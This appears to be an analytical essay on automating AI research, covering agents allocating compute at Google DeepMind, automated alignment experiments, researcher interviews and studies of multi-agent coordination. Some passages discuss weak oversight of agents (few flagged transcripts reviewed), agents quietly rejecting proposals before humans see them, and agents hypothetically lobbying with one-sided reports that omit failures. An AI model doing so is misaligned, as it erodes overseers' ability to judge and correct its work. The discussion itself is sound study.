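Google DeepMind is one of the first frontier labs to say publicly that its AI agents control some of its compute. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, said so on its podcast on November 19, 2026. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents choose experiments for the next Gemini model, manage the compute budget for those experiments and run them.

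Google hasn't disclosed how much compute the agents control, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) points out. It is also unclear which experiments they may run or when they need approval. They would have little more freedom than an ordinary search program if they controlled 0.1 percent of the chips and chose among settings an engineer had listed, but they would be doing much of a research lead's job if they controlled a fifth and could study any question.

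Kavukcuoglu also said that, as a safeguard, Google doesn't reward the content of agents' written reasoning during training, so they are less likely to learn to make it look acceptable. People can then read an agent's plan before it acts. This works only if a person or a reliable monitor reads the reasoning. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000.

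Later in November, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Gemini had recently become much more capable and its releases had sped up because AI systems were helping to improve themselves. His explanation doesn't show how much the agents' control of compute contributed. In the same interview, reported by موريس (2026) in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, he also credited investments the lab had chosen six or seven months earlier and said nothing had made it good overnight. He accepted that teams would inevitably compete for compute and money, and he helps settle disputes over TPUs, Google's own AI chips. People therefore still argue over the size of compute budgets, even though agents may now divide the chips within them.

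Anthropic gave agents a whole research problem. In April 2026 it published a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weak supervisor's own performance set the floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers set the ceiling. Researchers measured how much of the gap a method closed:

share of gap closed = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

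If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the actual gap in roughly a week. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

Two people working a 40-hour week would have had 80 hours between them, a tenth of what the agents had. At $350,000 a year each, two junior research scientists would have cost about $13,500 for the week. Anthropic spent about a third more than that on the agents and got a much better score.

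However, people had already done some important social work by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric. The agents therefore never had to convince anyone that the question was worth asking, and because their work was scored, they could share findings without arguing about whose were better. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a researcher at a frontier lab usually has to start persuading other teams when trying to apply a result at that scale.

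Anthropic has some evidence that Claude is getting better at smaller choices of direction. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64 percent. The increase suggests that a newer model would have avoided more of these detours, but it doesn't mean that Claude generally chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used moments when people had gone wrong.

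### How views differ between labs and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were at universities. The others worked at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

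Seventeen of the 25 participants expected AI systems to progress gradually from helping with code to doing research by themselves. A professor predicted that people would then become the bottleneck, and that companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means". Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Researchers disagreed more about the obstacles. Most of those at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path through incremental improvements. Academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs, though one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

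Participants had several explanations for the difference. Lab researchers had watched models overcome limits that critics once thought fundamental. Staff at the frontier companies regularly discussed self-improving AI with their leaders' encouragement, while an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a lab, and labs have a financial reason to promise a lot. So although lab researchers have better information about the technology, it's hard to know how much to discount their optimism.

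Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad. Eleven named compute as a possible constraint, and five named data. Field and colleagues list no constraint that involves winning support or coordinating teams. The closest is human time, which one frontier researcher expected to stop being a constraint once models could evaluate their own answers.

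This silence could mean that researchers expect organizational problems to be easy. It could also reflect the questions, since those about organizations covered matters such as whether a lab would release its most capable models. The sample is a weak basis for generalizing, because the interviewers didn't choose the 182 people they invited at random and found some through personal recommendations. The interviews also took place before agents at OpenAI or Anthropic had started working more hours than the people there.

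### Three ways to organize the work

How much social and organizational work a lab could eliminate depends on where it puts its AI agents. They could work inside human teams, form a mostly automated unit with its own compute budget, or run the entire lab.

| | Agents inside human teams | Mostly automated unit | Fully automated lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading | Research leads and colleagues | Leaders who fund the unit, and the flagship team | Owners, investors and governments |
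| Allocating compute | People | Agents within the unit, people between units | AI systems |
| Coordinating | People, who also manage agents | Agents within the unit, people where it meets other teams | AI systems |
| Setting direction | Mostly people | People choose the goal, agents choose the experiments | AI systems, within any limits the owners set |

Adding AI agents to human teams requires the least reorganization, and it leaves most of the social work in place. A researcher can ask an agent instead of a colleague for technical help. She still has to convince a research lead that her project deserves chips, and the lead still has to weigh it against other people's projects. Anthropic found that people make about 70 percent of the planning decisions in sessions with its coding agent, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions. An AI system classified the decisions, and the sessions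 weren't limited to research at frontier labs, but this division is a reasonable description of the arrangement.

**A mostly automated unit with its own compute** wouldn't need permission for each experiment. Suppose a human team runs 200 experiments a month, each requiring two hours of requests and scheduling. It also proposes six changes to the flagship model, each requiring 15 hours of presentations and joint testing. That makes 490 hours of social work. If an automated unit did the same research within a fixed budget, the 400 hours spent arranging experiments would disappear. The lab might spend 20 hours negotiating the budget, and the six proposals would still take 90, for a total of 110 hours.

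Agents could easily use up the saving. If they produce ten times as many proposals for the flagship model, the total rises to 920 hours, almost twice what the human team needed. The unit could avoid this by submitting only the best six of its 60 proposals. The total would stay at 110 hours, but the agents would have rejected 54 proposals that no person had seen. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they would have gained real authority over what went into the model, even if people formally approved every change.

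Someone also has to defend the unit's budget. OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get the chips it was promised, even with senior researchers to argue for it. Agents can't threaten to join a competitor, so when another team wants their chips, they will depend on a leader who believes in the unit or on a rule that nobody can easily change. A human sponsor would need evidence that the agents were using compute well, and if the agents prepared that evidence, someone else would have to check it.

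**A fully automated lab.** AI systems would develop their successors without human direction, execution, review or approval. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect to reach this point between 2027 and 2028. The lab would still have to handle allocation, coordinate work and set direction, as with the imagined staff of identical researchers. Persuasion inside the lab might largely disappear, though cooperating agents can fail in their own ways.

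The lab would still have to persuade people outside it. According to موريس, Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October 2026 after investors balked at its plan to spend $205 billion on AI that year. Alphabet would still have had to justify that spending if agents had replaced Google DeepMind's researchers. Governments may also want evidence that a lab is under control. Pistillo and colleagues have proposed a US reporting standard that would track how much review and decision-making companies have handed to AI.

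A few people could continue to deal with investors and governments and keep the right to approve the largest decisions. The AI systems would then need less social competence, because they would have to explain their work only to those people. But those people would be vouching for research they hadn't done and perhaps couldn't follow, and they would have learned nearly everything they knew about it from the AI systems.

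## Do groups of AI agents have coordination problems of their own?

Each AI agent in a group has its own instructions and its own record of what it has done, and it has to use tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to learn anything from the others. Real agents therefore don't start out like the imagined copies of one tireless researcher, which need few meetings or managers because they share everything they learn. Because of this difference, experiments with groups of agents can test whether AI researchers could do without an organization.

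### How agent groups are built

In many groups, a lead agent splits up a task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. Agents can also work as equals, messaging one another or sharing a written record. Some groups add separate agents to check results, ideally without seeing the reasoning behind them. In the simplest arrangement, several agents attempt the same task separately and pool their answers.

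Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records from seven popular early systems and found failure rates between 41 and 86.7 percent. They identified 14 kinds of failure, which came from poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes, and inadequate checking. Better designs improved performance by up to 15.6 percent with the same model, so the models weren't the only cause of failure.

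*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and MIT, compared the arrangements directly by testing 260 combinations of model, task type and arrangement. Each arrangement had the same tools and total budget. A turn here is one round of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Extra turns | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | – | 46.6% |
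| Separate agents, answers pooled | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Equals who discuss the task | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Lead agent with workers | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Lead agent, with workers who also message each other | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The average budget was 4,800 tokens, which gave a single agent about 670 tokens per turn and the most elaborate group about 110. Most of the groups solved about as many tasks as the single agent, but with far fewer tokens for reasoning at each turn.

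The averages combine very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, groups with a lead agent scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent, because one worker could read regulatory filings while another searched the news. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, agents working separately scored 70 percent lower than a single agent. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it, whereas a group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

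In the study, adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. Groups might therefore become less useful as models improve, but only if the budget stays fixed, and a lab may pay for more tokens to get a result sooner. The study also used models from 2025 and no more than nine agents.

### Do newer models coordinate better?

In January, *CooperBench* (2026) reported a "curse of coordination", in which cooperating agents did much worse than one agent with the same total workload. In November, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) still found the problem in pairs of agents given separate requests for the same software.

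Some requests conflicted. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters while another wants it in descending order, and both changes affect the same line. A single solution can satisfy both, but simply combining two separate solutions fails. Other requests were complementary, so the two agents had to agree on something they shared, such as the format in which one piece of code passes data to another. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8:

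| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Complementary requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent handles both | 62% | 86% |
| Second agent starts after the first finishes | 54% | 77% |
| Both work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Both work at once and can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, and each is told the other's request | 56% | 83% |

Agents did much better when they knew each other's requests, but being able to send messages helped little. They could have asked about the requests, but they often read messages too late or not at all. Sometimes they agreed on a correct design and then each left the merging to the other. Six combinations of software and open-weight models had the same difficulty, and their average success on conflicting requests fell from 60 to 19 percent.

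Agents that worked in sequence recovered most of the loss and used about as many tokens as agents that worked at once. Working in sequence doesn't suit a large group, though, because the hundredth agent would have to wait for 99 others. Giving the second agent the history of earlier edits raised the share of handoffs in which it overwrote the first agent's work from 15 to 30 percent, often because it judged the earlier edits against its own request and took them for mistakes.

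Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, found a different weakness when agents worked for separate people or organizations and couldn't see one another's files. In more than 2,500 runs, with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, no agent went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the others accepted this and stopped trying. Agents inside a lab could check claims more easily, but they would still have to decide to do so.

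Bigger groups also use more tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for an equivalent of Brooks's law by giving web-development tasks to groups of 1 to 32 agents. The researchers treat around eight agents as the efficient size because tokens per agent were lowest there. But total tokens rose with every increase in group size, so a single agent did the job with the fewest.

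Coordination failures have therefore persisted into 2026. The Claude models in these studies are all older than Claude Opus 5.5, which led the test of experiment design, so the evidence is less certain for the best models.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

A far larger group succeeded at a much harder task in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that they can.

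OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another but not other groups. Its researchers asked some groups to prove that flows in the Navier–Stokes problem stay smooth, and others to disprove it. They also tried easier problems. After nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours solving a related question about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), the researchers moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and passed these to the other groups.

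The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verify it.

The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes evidently did most of their thinking alone. The work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. If 10,000 agents did all of it, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages on average, or roughly three an hour. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs, so even if every message had been between a different pair, only about 5 percent of the pairs would have been in direct contact.

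Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. OpenAI used an internal model, so its actual costs may have been quite different.

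This success doesn't contradict the finding that groups often do no better than one agent on the same budget. Each agent had thousands of times more tokens than Kim and colleagues gave an entire group. OpenAI also didn't report testing one agent with the same total budget. That test would hardly be practical, because a single agent writing at the same speed would have needed about 100 years. It's less clear how much the messages helped, because nobody ran 10,000 agents that couldn't communicate.

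People also did some of the organizing. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. The researchers chose the problems, decided when to focus on one, and arranged for the groups to share ideas.

### Why a training run is harder to divide

Mathematicians can often split a proof into smaller statements, called lemmas. Once one agent has proved a lemma, the others can use it without knowing how the agent proved it. A computer can also check the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote it. Failed attempts waste only the tokens they use. If 40 groups each had an independent 5 percent chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one would succeed is 87 percent.

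A flagship training run has almost the opposite structure from a proof search. Failed proof attempts can be ignored, but every change in a training run affects the same model. If 20 changes go into the model and each has a 5 percent chance of seriously harming it, the chance that none of them does is only 36 percent. Changes that passed their tests separately may also interfere with each other, and no program can certify in advance that the finished model will be good.

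Agents can still do much of the research before a flagship run the way they searched for the proof, by trying many small experiments and keeping the ones with the best scores. They have more trouble when a good score doesn't guarantee that the result will hold up at full scale, and when somebody has to choose which successful changes to combine.

### AlphaLab, a small automated lab

In *ALPHALAB*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a research system they built at Morgan Stanley. Once it has a dataset and a goal, it can work without human help. An Explorer agent studies the data and reads earlier research. A Builder writes the code that will score the experiments, a Critic that hasn't seen the Builder's work in progress looks for errors, and a Tester runs automated checks. The researchers had to limit the number of rounds because a model told to find problems will keep finding them.

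The experiments themselves have a clear division of labor:

- **Proposing:** a Strategist agent reads the results so far and suggests new experiments.
- **Running:** Worker agents write the code, repair failures and analyze results. An ordinary program, with no AI model in it, assigns the chips.
- **Selecting:** the score ranks the experiments, and the Strategist decides which ideas to develop and which planned experiments to cancel.

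Workers never talk to one another. They learn from earlier experiments only through a shared "playbook", which the Strategist updates with what worked and what failed. If more than 40 percent of recent experiments fail, a Supervisor agent looks for a common cause and corrects the instructions.

In one test, AlphaLab had 50 experiments to find the best way to train a small language model in 20 minutes on one chip. The score measured prediction error, so lower was better. With GPT-5.2, AlphaLab scored 0.970. A single agent that kept changing its code and undoing whatever didn't help scored 1.020 with the same number of experiments, at about a third of the cost in model calls.

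Hogan and colleagues report that removing the playbook worsened the score by 2.5 percent, to 0.994. But when they repeated the experimental phase of the full system for a total of five runs, the average was also 0.994, so the test provides no real evidence that the playbook helped. Skipping the initial exploration had a clearer effect, since the score of 1.091 was worse than all five runs of the full system.

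Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 improved the score to 0.758, a much bigger gain than came from replacing the single agent with the organization. For a small problem with an exact score, a better model may help more than a better arrangement of agents.

### Problems that human labs also have

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that failures in agent groups often mirror those of human teams but can be more common. For example, agents still have to divide scarce compute. AlphaLab's program allocates it in a fixed order: repairing failed experiments, then analyzing finished ones, then starting new ones. This rule works because every experiment serves the same goal, so it wouldn't help a lab decide how to split chips between safety research and a new architecture.

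Agents may also use their share badly. In *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Many models stopped after little exploration or used all their time without producing a valid solution. Those agents worked alone, but agents that can't manage their own time would probably also have trouble managing a cluster that others are waiting to use.

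**Conflicting changes** also become more common as groups grow. In scripted tests with up to 32 agents rewriting the same file, *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) found one fewer conflict than agents, so 32 agents produced 31 conflicts. Automatic warnings didn't help because they arrived after the agents had made their edits. Scheduling the work in advance removed every conflict, but this requires knowing which tasks will conflict.

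Some collisions are hard to predict because the changes don't touch the same lines. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) built tasks around 12 functions in Django, a tool for building websites, and found that 97 percent of the changes interfered with each other even though they merged cleanly. An ideal message about the other agent's change fixed 82 percent of these failures. The researchers designed the tasks to cause interference, so the rate in ordinary projects is probably much lower.

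Groups must also **pass on context**. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) gave coding agents a shared log of who was doing what. The share of work that repeated another agent's task fell from 78 percent to zero, and useful output more than tripled. Sarkar was testing his own software, but the remedy is plausible because the agents had lacked only a simple fact. A log helps less when agents don't wait for information or look for it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents routinely submitted their work before others had replied, and did so more often in larger groups. Some reported documents as missing when an agent they had never contacted had them.

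### When copies agree

Copies of one model can also share blind spots. Suppose a research lead thinks a proposed change is equally likely to help or not, and asks three reviewers who are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and all three say the change will help, the probability that it will is about 98 percent. If they are copies that always give the same answer, the probability is only 80 percent, because the second and third reviews add no information.

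Copies of the same model explore different possibilities, but some mistakes affect all of them. AlphaLab's five runs with GPT-5.2 started from the same information and produced scores from 0.964 to 1.020. A smaller model, GPT-5.1-mini, ran 33 experiments and calculated the score incorrectly in every one, so more copies of it would have produced more useless results. It recorded the error in its playbook only after using up its budget.

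*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. Human groups also pressure dissenters, and people who trained at the same universities can share blind spots too. But a lab of several hundred people has people from varied backgrounds without trying, while a lab that copies its best model 10,000 times has to create variety deliberately. A fresh Critic, like AlphaLab's, hasn't picked up the Builder's assumptions during the project, but it may have learned the same ones in training, and it may favor work that resembles its own.

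Using different models is an obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In AlphaLab, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each settled on a different design for the language model. But when Kim and colleagues tested mixed groups, those with a lead agent scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups of only the stronger model. Mixed groups of equals gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. A lab might do better to have different models investigate a question separately and then compare their results.

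### Human problems that disappear

During the project, OpenAI moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and replaced their model with a newer version. Human mathematicians who had spent days on another problem might have objected to dropping it, and new staff would have needed time to catch up. The agents also worked around the clock without shifts.

The agents had no reason to compete for credit because they had no careers to advance, but the people around them did. OpenAI had started the project after hearing a rumor that turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had solved a version of the related fluid problem. OpenAI acknowledged that they had solved that version first and said its researchers and agents hadn't seen their work. It also said it couldn't rule out that anonymized data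 from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though this was unlikely.

Rivalry could return if agents worked for different teams. Suppose each team at a lab had its own agents and told them to get as many chips as possible for its project. Even without ambitions of their own, the agents would have a reason to present their team's results favorably and leave out its failures. The research lead would again have to allocate chips based on one-sided reports, and the agents could keep lobbying without getting tired.
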